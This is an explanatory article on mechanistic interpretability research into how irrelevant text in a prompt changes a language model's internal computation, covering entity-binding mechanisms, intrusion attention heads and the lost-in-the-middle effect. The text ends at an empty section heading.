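# How irrelevant context changes the internal algorithm a language model uses

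## What does it mean for a model to use a different internal algorithm?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't write the steps the trained network uses to get from a question to an answer. Training produces those steps, so researchers have to work them out by studying the finished network. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

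Semantically irrelevant context is anything in a prompt that changes neither the question nor the evidence for the right answer, such as a page of unrelated prose before the question, a change of layout or a row of dots before the answer. It can still change how a model computes the answer, sometimes while barely changing the model's score. A developer who tests a model on short, tidy prompts and then releases it for use with long, untidy ones is assuming that it works the same way in both settings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that whether test results carry over to real use depends on the mechanism behind them, which tests of behaviour alone cannot identify.

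### Inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study because it is small enough to analyze in detail, has 12 layers.

Researchers call the running vector at each text position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Layers contain two sorts of component: attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on one position at a time and often supply stored facts. Because the components only add, the stream after layer ℓ is, apart from some rescaling, a plain sum:

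h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector for the original token, and every other term is the contribution of one block. Researchers can use the sum to examine how much a single head contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, the raw scores of the candidate next tokens, and then converts those into probabilities.

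A model's mechanism, or internal algorithm, is the procedure that leads from its input to its output. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. They check a proposed circuit by ablation: they disable everything outside it, for instance by setting those components to zero or to their average values, and see how much of the behaviour is left. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, express the result as a faithfulness score:

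faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit disabled, and ∅ is the model with the circuit disabled too. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than ∅. Ablation is known to miss some components that matter, because models often contain redundant pathways. If the answer stays the same after a component is removed, the model may still have been using that component until a backup replaced it.

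An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, is more precise. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces an internal state in one run with the same state from the other. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the method to a GPT-2 small model they had trained to add three numbers. If the model adds the first two numbers and then the third, some internal state should hold 7 during the run on 6 + 1 + 8. Putting that state into the run on 2 + 3 + 4 should change the answer from 9 to 11. If this works across many pairs of prompts, the hypothesis has causal support. In this experiment the three numbers stayed separate up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In the layers between, no single hypothesis fitted every input, and Pîslar and colleagues concluded that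 the network was in different computational states for different sums.

### Outputs, written reasoning and mechanism

Extra text can change a model's outputs, its written reasoning, or its internal mechanism, and each kind of change requires different evidence. Researchers can detect a change in outputs by asking the same questions with and without the extra text and comparing the answers. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, and comparing these reasoning traces shows whether the written reasoning has changed. Neither comparison shows whether the mechanism has changed. Studying the mechanism requires access to the model's internal states, and causal claims also require the ability to alter them. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property from the internal states, can show that the information is present but not whether the model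 uses it.

A change at one level is weak evidence of a change at the others. A model can follow the same procedure and still give a new wrong answer because its inputs have become noisier. It can also change its mechanism completely and still give the same answers. Written reasoning is just as ambiguous. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems when other material surrounded them. The models might have used a different method, or the same method with less checking, and we can't tell which from the token count.

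### The table of doubles

Two programs can double whole numbers in different ways. One looks up the answer in a stored table of the doubles of 1 to 20, and the other adds the number to itself. They give the same results for every number from 1 to 20, but only the second can double 21, because the table has no entry for it.

Running the first twenty tests a thousand times would not distinguish the two mechanisms. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking whether written reasoning is faithful, contains a short proof that if two mechanisms respond identically to every test a detector may use, any score the detector computes from those responses is also identical. A wider range of tests, such as one that includes the number 21, can distinguish them, and so can examining the internal states.

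Real networks show the same ambiguity. Some networks first memorise the training examples and begin to get new examples right only much later in training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes this to two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, both of which do well on the training data. The two compete when the training set is of intermediate size, and one network trained on such a set settled at 83% accuracy on new examples.

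Modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face (8 + 6 = 2), is harder to interpret. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks of similar structure can learn either of two procedures for it, called Clock and Pizza, and that a network often runs several imperfect copies of Pizza side by side. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both procedures implement a single, more abstract one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. So whether two networks use "different algorithms" depends on the level of description. The same is true within one model. If padding moved a computation to other attention heads that carried out the same steps, the circuit would change but the algorithm would not.

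Even interventions may fail to single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, then listed every circuit and tested two candidate algorithms. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and both algorithms got perfect scores on the causal tests. This is a serious objection to claiming that a model uses one particular algorithm, but a weaker objection to claiming that its computation differs between two prompts. If the same intervention has one effect in a clean prompt and another in a padded prompt, something in the computation has changed, even if we can't identify the algorithm used in either.

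### Switch, reweighting or interference

The change could be a switch, in which one mechanism replaces another, or a reweighting, in which the same mechanisms stay active but contribute to the answer in different proportions. The extra text could also interfere with a mechanism without changing it.

The doubling example shows how to tell these apart. Suppose a single network contains both the table and the adding routine, and a researcher corrupts one table entry so that 7 leads to 15. On a short prompt, the network doubles 7 and answers 15, so it is using the table. The researcher then puts a page of unrelated prose before the question. If the answer becomes 14 and the table no longer has any effect on it, the network has switched to the routine. Under a reweighting, both 14 and 15 get support on both prompts, and the added prose shifts the balance between their logits, perhaps without changing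 the answer. Under interference, 15 remains the only number with real support, but its lead over everything else shrinks, and copying the internal state from the short run restores that lead. If the table were intact, the network could answer 14 in all of these cases, and an accuracy score would not distinguish them.

There is no sharp boundary between switching mechanisms and reweighting them, since a mechanism whose share falls to nearly nothing is in effect gone. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, drew the line with a threshold, ε. They call a model algorithmically stable over a set of tasks if the distance between its circuits for any two of them never exceeds ε, and they speak of an algorithmic phase transition where the distance reaches ε. They tested Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, on additions of numbers with one to eight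 digits. The important attention heads formed distinct patterns depending on whether the two numbers were equally long, one of them had a single digit, or neither was true. Changing the length of a number changes the question, so this isn't an example of irrelevant context. The measure also doesn't show what kind of change took place, because it only records which heads matter. Many of the heads that mattered for the last group of sums also mattered for the other groups, which looks more like a blend than a clean replacement.

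Other researchers assume that mechanisms coexist. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced how recalling a stored fact competes with repeating a false statement from the prompt, and how one comes to dominate the prediction. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation among attention heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. A test that attributes each mechanism to a few heads may therefore work less well on newer models.

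A circuit can also score well on faithfulness when it mixes two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The combined circuit contained parts of both mechanisms. Finding one faithful circuit for a mix of clean and padded prompts therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for both. It is safer to find a circuit for each condition and test it on the other. If both circuits fail this test, that is the best evidence of separate mechanisms. If only one fails, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap.

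### Kinds of irrelevant context

Researchers have used very different kinds of material as irrelevant context, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect a model in the same way. Random words, unrelated prose and earlier unrelated tasks all count as padding when researchers use them to lengthen a prompt.

| Kind | Example | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Unconnected words in a row | Unlike most text that users send |
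| Unrelated prose | A passage from a novel before a question | Changes length and content together |
| Unrelated earlier tasks | A finished translation earlier in the conversation | May suggest a style or length for the next answer |
| A single unrelated sentence | "Computers are useful." | Adds content with very little length |
| Format | Multiple choice instead of free text | May change the form of the answer, such as a letter for a word |
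| Filler tokens | A row of dots before the answer | Gives the model extra positions at which to compute |
| Batch padding tokens | Blanks that software adds to equalise prompt lengths | The model should never read them, so an effect suggests a software fault |

Even a few words of added context can have different effects depending on what kind of text they are. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how adding different openings to the prompt "The capital of Germany is" changed the logit of "Berlin". "Computers are useful." lowered it by 1.1, and the single word "Calculator." lowered it by only 0.2. "The capital of France is Paris." raised it by 1.8, though it gives no information about Germany.

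That last result shows why worked examples are a borderline case. They don't change the question, but they show the model what sort of answer to give. Descriptions of software tools that a model may call are also borderline, because they show it what it can do even when the question needs no tool. If a model changes mechanism after seeing either, it may be responding sensibly to the information.

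### From lost accuracy to internal change

The early studies measured accuracy. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made 58,052 variants of 100 school arithmetic problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. OpenAI's models of the time solved every variant of at most 18% of the problems they had solved in their original form. This criterion is strict, because one failure among hundreds of variants counts against a problem. When the researchers drew 20 answers per problem, at least one was right up to 99.7% of the time. The models could evidently still solve the problems, which fits interference and reweighting equally well.

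Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) isolated the effect of input length in *Same Task, More Tokens*. They wrote true-or-false questions that required two facts, and embedded the facts in up to 3,000 tokens of other text. Mean accuracy across five models, including GPT-4, fell from 0.92 to 0.68. It fell with length even when the added text only repeated the relevant paragraphs, so distraction by irrelevant material cannot fully explain the drop. The researchers studied only inputs and outputs so that they could include models whose internals are not public. All five models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current ones.

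Later researchers still compared the same question with and without the extra text, but they measured what happened inside the model. Kukreja and colleagues did this for single sentences and paragraphs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) scattered filler sentences among facts that a model must look up. They found three lookup mechanisms whose relative strength shifts as the amount of filler grows. Their models ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters and had public weights, which this kind of work requires.

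## Does filler text change how a model looks things up in its prompt?

To answer many questions, a language model has to look up something earlier in its prompt, such as which customer placed which order. Researchers call keeping track of what goes with what "binding". Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied binding with simple lists. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", for example, the model should answer "Ann". They had identified the lookup mechanisms before adding any filler, so they knew what to measure. This makes their study the most direct test of whether filler changes a mechanism.

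### Three ways to find an item

Earlier studies suggested that models find items by position. Under this positional mechanism, the model locates "pie" in the second clause and then takes the person from that clause. The evidence for this was good for lists of two or three clauses but weaker for lists of seven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed that models also use two other mechanisms.

The lexical mechanism matches words. When asked what Ann loves, the model retrieves "pie", the item it has stored with "Ann", wherever that clause is in the list.

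This doesn't work for the question "Who loves pie?", because attention heads never copy information backwards, from later words to earlier ones. When the model processes "pie" in "Ann loves pie", it can add information about Ann to the vector at that position. But the vector at "Ann" contains nothing about pie, which comes later, so a search for the word stored together with "pie" would find no match at "Ann".

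The model therefore needs an extra step. It finds "pie" in the list, where it has stored a pointer to "Ann", and then follows the pointer to the word "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the reflexive mechanism, because the pointer starts at "Ann" and leads back to it.

They tested for the extra step by blocking attention between positions. Without blocking, the model answered about 98% of questions correctly. For questions that depend on the reflexive mechanism, they blocked the question word from reading its match in the list and the token just after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 alone reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that can use the lexical mechanism, they blocked the question word from reading all of the listed items in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. These results fit the explanation well, because a lexical search needs only the word in the question, whereas a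 reflexive one must first fetch a pointer from the list.

### Making the mechanisms disagree

All three mechanisms produce the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts for which the mechanisms produce different ones under an interchange intervention.

In the first prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The model answers "tea". In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The model answers "pie".

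The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt and put it in the same place in the first run. They did this at the last layer where the vector holds the information for the lookup but not yet the result. The model then completed the first run using the first list, but with lookup information from the second prompt. Its answer depends on what kind of information it uses:

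| Mechanism | Information from the second prompt | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The answer goes with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | The intervention has no effect | tea |

The intervention might have produced the reflexive result by copying a finished answer instead of a pointer, since "pie" was the correct answer to the second prompt. To check, the researchers replaced the second prompt's answer with a word that didn't appear in the first list, such as "cod". A copied answer would have made the model output "cod". Instead, the model fell back on position and output an item at or near the second prompt's position, so the vector contained a pointer at that layer. When the researchers intervened one layer later, the model did output the second prompt's answer,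 because by then it had completed the lookup.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these interventions on lists of up to 20 entity groups, their term for sets of linked words such as "Ann" and "pie". In the longest lists, position controlled the answer only for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that matched none of the three mechanisms came from a group close to the one that position indicated. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered most in the middle of the list. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first word of its group, and on the lexical one when it was the last. In groups of three, it used both to find the middle word.

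The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine did two of the tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Two of the smaller models did all ten tasks, which included laboratory experiments and a Python dictionary. The pattern also held when the researchers randomly varied the wording of the groups.

### The mixture as a formula

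Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that predicts the model's answer after an intervention. It gives each group i in the list a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Y_i is the predicted logit of the candidate answer in group i. i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the example, they are 2, 1 and 3, which correspond to jam, ale and pie.

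The first term is the positional mechanism. N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its peak at i_P, so nearby groups also get some support. The weight w_pos sets its overall strength, and σ sets its width. The width depends on the place in the list:

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here n is the number of groups, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. The fitted curve is narrow near the beginning and end of the list and wide in the middle.

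The other two terms each support a single group. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for the group the lexical mechanism points to and 0 for every other group. The weight w_lex[i_L] can vary with that group's place in the list. The reflexive term works the same way. In the example, "ale" gets the lexical weight plus a little positional support from being next to the second group. "Jam" gets the peak of the bell curve, and "tea" gets only its tail.

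To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20 groups, or 1.2 million in total. They averaged the model's output probabilities for each combination and used 70% of these averages for fitting. On the test data, they compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities using a similarity score that is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The full formula scored 0.95 on average. A version that assumed the model always takes the item at exactly position i_P, which was the prevailing view, scored 0.44. Spreading the probability evenly over all the groups scored 0.5.

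The scores for versions with parts removed show what each mechanism contributes. These are for Gemma-2-2b-it on the music task:

| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
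| Bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The two new mechanisms matter less than the gap between 0.95 and 0.44 suggests. Much of the gap comes from assuming that position picks out exactly one group, which lowers the score sharply when the model chooses a neighbour. Treating position as a bell curve, with no other mechanism, already scores between 0.69 and 0.84. The new mechanisms are still necessary, since removing the relevant one lowers the score by about 0.2 when the answer is first or last in its group.

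The formula is also a simplification, because it has no term for how the mechanisms affect one another. The researchers found, for example, that when the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to groups close together, the lexical contribution grew and the positional one shrank. The formula still fits well. With Qwen2.5-7b-it and a second task, the full version scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

### Adding filler

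Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences that contain no people or objects for the model to track, such as "this is a known fact" and "this logic is easy to follow". They placed increasing amounts of this text between the entity groups, up to 500 tokens in each gap and about 10,000 tokens in the whole prompt. At each level, they repeated the interventions and counted how many answers followed each mechanism.

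The mixture stayed stable even when filler made the prompt ten times longer. With still more filler, fewer answers followed the lexical mechanism, and slightly more followed position or landed near it. The near misses also spread further from the position. At 10,000 tokens, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but it was still fairly strong in the second half. Position could still become more influential overall because the overall share is an average over all the groups.

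The model used the same mechanisms with and without filler, but their shares changed gradually. The positional signal also became less precise, so there was some interference. The small rise in the positional share is harder to interpret. The shares must add up to 100%, so a weaker lexical mechanism would raise the other shares even if the other mechanisms had not become stronger.

The evidence on filler is also narrow. The experiments without filler covered nine models and ten tasks, but the main results with filler come from the smallest model, Gemma-2-2b-it, on the boxes task. Gemma 2 models have a context window of 8,192 tokens, which might explain part of the loss of positional information at 10,000 tokens. The gradual shift at shorter lengths is better evidence about padding in normal use.

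Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a further test, reported in the appendix, to see whether the changes they saw as lists grew came from the number of groups the model had to track or from the length of the prompt. They took lists of 3 to 19 groups and added filler until each was as long as a list of 20. The filler changed the mixture only slightly, and the number of groups explained most of the difference. This test covers only short prompts, since 20 short clauses come to a few hundred tokens at most, so it doesn't rule out the larger effect of thousands of filler tokens.

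Gur-Arieh and colleagues deliberately kept people and objects out of their filler, but most real documents mention many of them. If the number of things a model has to track matters more than length, a page from a novel could change the mixture more than a page of "this is a known fact". They didn't test this.

### Did accuracy stay the same?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the prompts with filler, so their experiment shows that filler changed the mixture, but not whether the model still answered correctly.

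In their conference slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the three researchers report that accuracy stayed above 98% as they added entity groups to the list, while the models relied less on position. This is a clear case of a mechanism changing while accuracy stays stable. It also has some bearing on irrelevant context. If the question is what Ann loves, adding "Tim loves tea" changes neither the question nor the evidence for its answer. But the added clause is an unusual kind of irrelevant context, because it has the same form as the relevant clause and the model could easily confuse the two.

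The formula suggests how accuracy can stay the same. On an ordinary prompt, i_P, i_L and i_R are all the same group, so all three terms raise the right answer's score. If the lexical term weakens, the right answer's lead shrinks, but it can still score highest because of the other two terms. This is supported by an experiment in the appendix, where the researchers made position and one of the other mechanisms point to the same item and the model consistently chose it.

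### Other models and other prompts

Later studies support parts of this account but also give reasons not to apply it to every model. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for binding information inside attention heads. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from an earlier token to determine how much to copy from the earlier one. The researchers compared query-key pairs that matched on a feature with pairs that didn't, keeping everything else the same, to isolate the part of the vectors that encodes the feature. They applied this method to the binding features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had described and found them in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. The method finds only features that a researcher has already defined, so it could miss another mechanism.

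Worked examples may change how models use position. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used prompts in which someone removes an object from a box. The removal also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, in a pattern that suggested a blurred positional signal like the one in the lists. With two worked examples at the start of the prompt, this blurring was much weaker, if present at all. The paper suggests that the examples may have changed the mechanism, and that the effect may differ between models. If so, a mixture measured without examples may not describe the same model when its prompt includes them.

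The largest models may use other mechanisms. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that several smaller models struggled with a task that seems to require storing more than one binding at a single token, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it. The paper suggests these two models may have developed more sophisticated ways of binding, but it infers this from their answers, not their internal states. Newer models have since replaced both, and it is unknown whether filler affects lookup in current frontier models in the same way.

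### Lost in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that their results could explain the well-known "lost in the middle" effect. When a model answers a question from a stack of documents, it tends to do best if the relevant document comes first or last and worst if it is in the middle. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce the effect, points out that users can count only on a model's accuracy at its worst position, which the effect lowers.

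The effect of position is now small in the best models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, placed the relevant one at five different points and asked 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a model close in size to the Gemma model in the filler experiment. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 it was 2.1 points, small enough that much of it could be due to chance. Position made almost no difference to models that reason at length before answering.

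The researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that filler weakens the lexical mechanism and leaves the model more dependent on a positional signal that is too imprecise away from the ends of the list. This is plausible, but their experiments don't include a case in which the model was lost in the middle. They report no accuracy for padded prompts, and accuracy without padding was above 98%. The pattern at 10,000 tokens also differs somewhat from the usual curve, which is lowest near the centre. Positional information was weak through most of the first half of the list and stronger in the second half.

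Another explanation is the basic design of these networks, not their lookup mechanisms. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) showed mathematically that this design gives the beginning and end of a prompt more influence even before training. Early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them in each layer. The last token has a direct route to the output through the residual stream, while tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Chowdhury found the same U-shaped pattern of influence in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2, which have not yet learned to look anything up. Researchers whose work MIT News described in June 2025 also pointed to design and suggested reducing the bias by changing which tokens can attend to which others, removing some attention layers or making better use of the signals that mark each token's position.

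The two explanations are compatible. The design of the network could make positional information weak in the middle, and training could then produce lexical and reflexive mechanisms that compensate. Filler would then cause errors by weakening those mechanisms. Researchers could test this by taking a padded prompt where the model gives a wrong answer about an item in the middle, restoring the lexical signal, and checking whether the answer becomes right.

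## How does an unrelated sentence change the computation of an answer?

A model completes "The capital of Germany is" from what it learned in training, since the prompt doesn't contain the answer. An unrelated sentence at the start of the prompt still changes how strongly the model favours that answer. Kukreja and colleagues traced this effect through five models with public weights, checking what the added sentence had changed at each stage.

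### What different openings do to "Berlin"

They compared six openings by how much each one changed the logit of "Berlin".

| Kind of opening | Text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
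| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| False | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

Five words about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as a statement that the capital is Munich. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so if another token's logit stays the same, a drop of 1.1 in the logit of "Berlin" divides the odds of "Berlin" against that token by about 3, and a drop of 2.3 divides them by about 10.

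Irrelevant text also changes the logits of competing answers, so its effect is smaller than it looks from the right answer's logit alone. Across a set of factual questions, a short irrelevant opening lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45 on average, but it lowered the answer's lead over its best competitor by only 0.28, because the competitor's logit fell too. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered the logit by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the short opening raised the right answer's logit by 0.52, and only the long one lowered it.

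Kukreja and colleagues tried irrelevant openings of 1 to 300 tokens and found that the drop in performance levelled off at about 50 tokens. The drop was similar when they put the irrelevant text after the question, so its position at the start of the prompt can't be the cause.

### From "Germany" to the answer

The sentence about computers does not seem to stop the model from retrieving facts about Germany. At the word "Germany", the MLP blocks add facts associated with the country to the residual stream. Kukreja and colleagues measured how much more these additions favoured words associated with the subject than words associated with another subject. The irrelevant opening barely changed this measure. When the researchers cancelled the early MLP output at the subject, the right answer's logit fell by 3.1 to 5.5 without an opening and by 3.1 to 4.6 with one, depending on the model. The similar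 drops suggest that the model depends on this step in both cases, although the researchers cancelled everything those blocks had written, not only the facts.

The MLP blocks add associated information at "Computers" too, and some attention heads then copy the word to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. To check that these heads copy, the researchers replaced what a head read at one word with what it would have read at another, without changing where the head attended. The head's output moved towards the new word.

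Attention heads copy "Computers" to the answer position, but this copying causes little of the drop in the logit of the right answer, "Berlin". When the researchers stopped eight of the copying heads from attending to the irrelevant opening, that logit changed by about 0.1 in Pythia-6.9B and by 0.01 or less in the other four models.

Other attention heads, in the middle layers, pick out words of the type the question requires, such as a city. These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a correct answer stated in the opening, but only about 1% to unrelated text.

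Even so, the output of the middle layers had changed. The researchers replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the network, at the answer position, with their outputs from the run without an opening. In every model except Qwen, this restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. Blocking the same heads from attending to the opening raised the logit by at most 0.17. The sentence about computers therefore seems to affect these heads mainly indirectly, through internal states it had already altered.

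Replacing all of the heads' output is too crude to be a remedy because, in the same four models, it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a helpful opening.

### Intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues then looked for individual heads that attend to the irrelevant text and, when it is present, contribute less to the right answer. They call these intrusion heads and rank them with a score:

s(h) = (1/N) Σ_i a_h(i) · max(0, D_h^clean(i) − D_h^irr(i))

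The sum runs over N pairs of prompts, one with an irrelevant opening and one without. a_h(i) is the share of head h's attention from the answer position that goes to the irrelevant opening. D_h is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured by comparing the head's output with the residual stream direction for that answer. D^clean is this contribution without the opening, and D^irr is the contribution with it. Because of the max(0, …), the sum counts only cases where the opening reduces the head's contribution.

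Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to "Computers are useful", and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The head adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the sum. A head adds nothing if its contribution to "Berlin" stays the same or if it gives no attention to the sentence.

The score selects heads for losing support, so treating the loss as a discovery would be circular. To find where the loss comes from, which the score doesn't show, the researchers split each head's output into a part P, which it draws from the opening, and a part U, which it draws from everything else. They used twenty high-scoring heads per model, leaving out heads that matter for reading useful context.

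P strengthened words from the opening, such as "Computers", but had almost no effect on "Berlin". Nearly all of the lost support was in U. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' combined contribution to the right answer fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of that drop came from the opening. Less support came from the subject and from the words that state the relation, such as "capital". In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest loss came from the last position. The sentence about computers reduces the support for "Berlin" that the heads get from the question, rather than lowering "Berlin" directly.

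The heads' smaller contribution in GPT-2 XL and Qwen fits reasonably well with the opening drawing attention away from the question, since each head's attention has to add up to 100%. In Llama, the heads gave 9 percentage points more attention to the opening, but 8 of those came from the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the question. The smaller contribution in Llama must therefore come mostly from changes in what the heads read, not from how much attention they had left.

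The researchers compared the irrelevant opening with neutral filler of exactly the same length, instead of with no opening. Words such as "Computers" still gained support, but the difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably. For these heads, a good part of the lost support therefore seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt, whatever it is about.

The unrelated sentence seems to interfere with a single mechanism. The model retrieves the same facts about Germany and depends on them about as much as before, but the signal that reaches the answer is weaker. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the model works out the capital in a different way.

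### Repairing the damage

If these heads cause the problem, stopping them from reading irrelevant text should help. Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of its attention heads, again excluding those that matter for reading useful context. They then blocked attention from the answer position to the context in these heads. If a head gave a share a of its attention to the context, blocking changes its output from P + U to U/(1 − a), where P is the part from the context and U is the rest. When a is 20%, this removes P and increases U by a quarter.

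They chose the heads once, on factual questions, and tested them on four other tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. GSM-DC and GSM-IC are school arithmetic problems with irrelevant quantities or an irrelevant sentence added. HotpotQA asks questions that need two passages, here mixed with other Wikipedia paragraphs, and PubMedQA asks about a medical abstract, here followed by irrelevant ones. The results are the share of lost accuracy that each intervention recovered:

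| Task | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Clean state restored at the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking twenty heads recovered less than masking ten because the larger set included heads that also read useful context. Recovery also varied widely around the average. With eight extra paragraphs on HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and masking ten heads raised it to 47%. With four extra paragraphs, masking made no difference. The PubMedQA figure is also uncertain. In the conditions with results for all three interventions, masking ten heads recovered 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

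The 97.6% figure is limited evidence about the mechanism. To get it, the researchers also ran the model on the clean prompt and copied the residual stream at the answer position from that run into the distracted run each time the model produced a token. They did this with only two layers left to run, when the vector already holds most of the answer, so the copy would restore the answer even if the irrelevant text had made the model switch to a different mechanism. The result does show that the last two layers still work normally. On factual questions, the researchers also restored the early, middle and late thirds of Llama's network separately, and recovered 6%, 67% and 94% of the drop in the logit caused by a short opening. So the harm at the answer position builds up after the early layers.

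Masking the heads does surprisingly little on the kind of question that Kukreja and colleagues used to find them. In Llama, adding "Computers are useful" lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, and masking ten of the heads raised it by only about 0.01. Replacing the full output of the top twenty heads with their clean output recovered 24% of the loss, compared with 2% for twenty random heads. The heads therefore contribute to the effect, but most of it in Llama must pass through other components. The large recoveries come from tasks where the added text is often similar to the relevant text, which makes the two easier to confuse.

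The same heads seem to be involved in different tasks. When the researchers ranked the heads separately for each task, at least nine of the top ten were the same as on factual questions. But the four models they tested are base models, not trained to follow instructions, and none has more than about 8 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test code, long conversations or attempts to get around a model's safety training. Their mask also requires the context to be marked in the prompt, and it can't distinguish relevant context from irrelevant context.

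### One stray word

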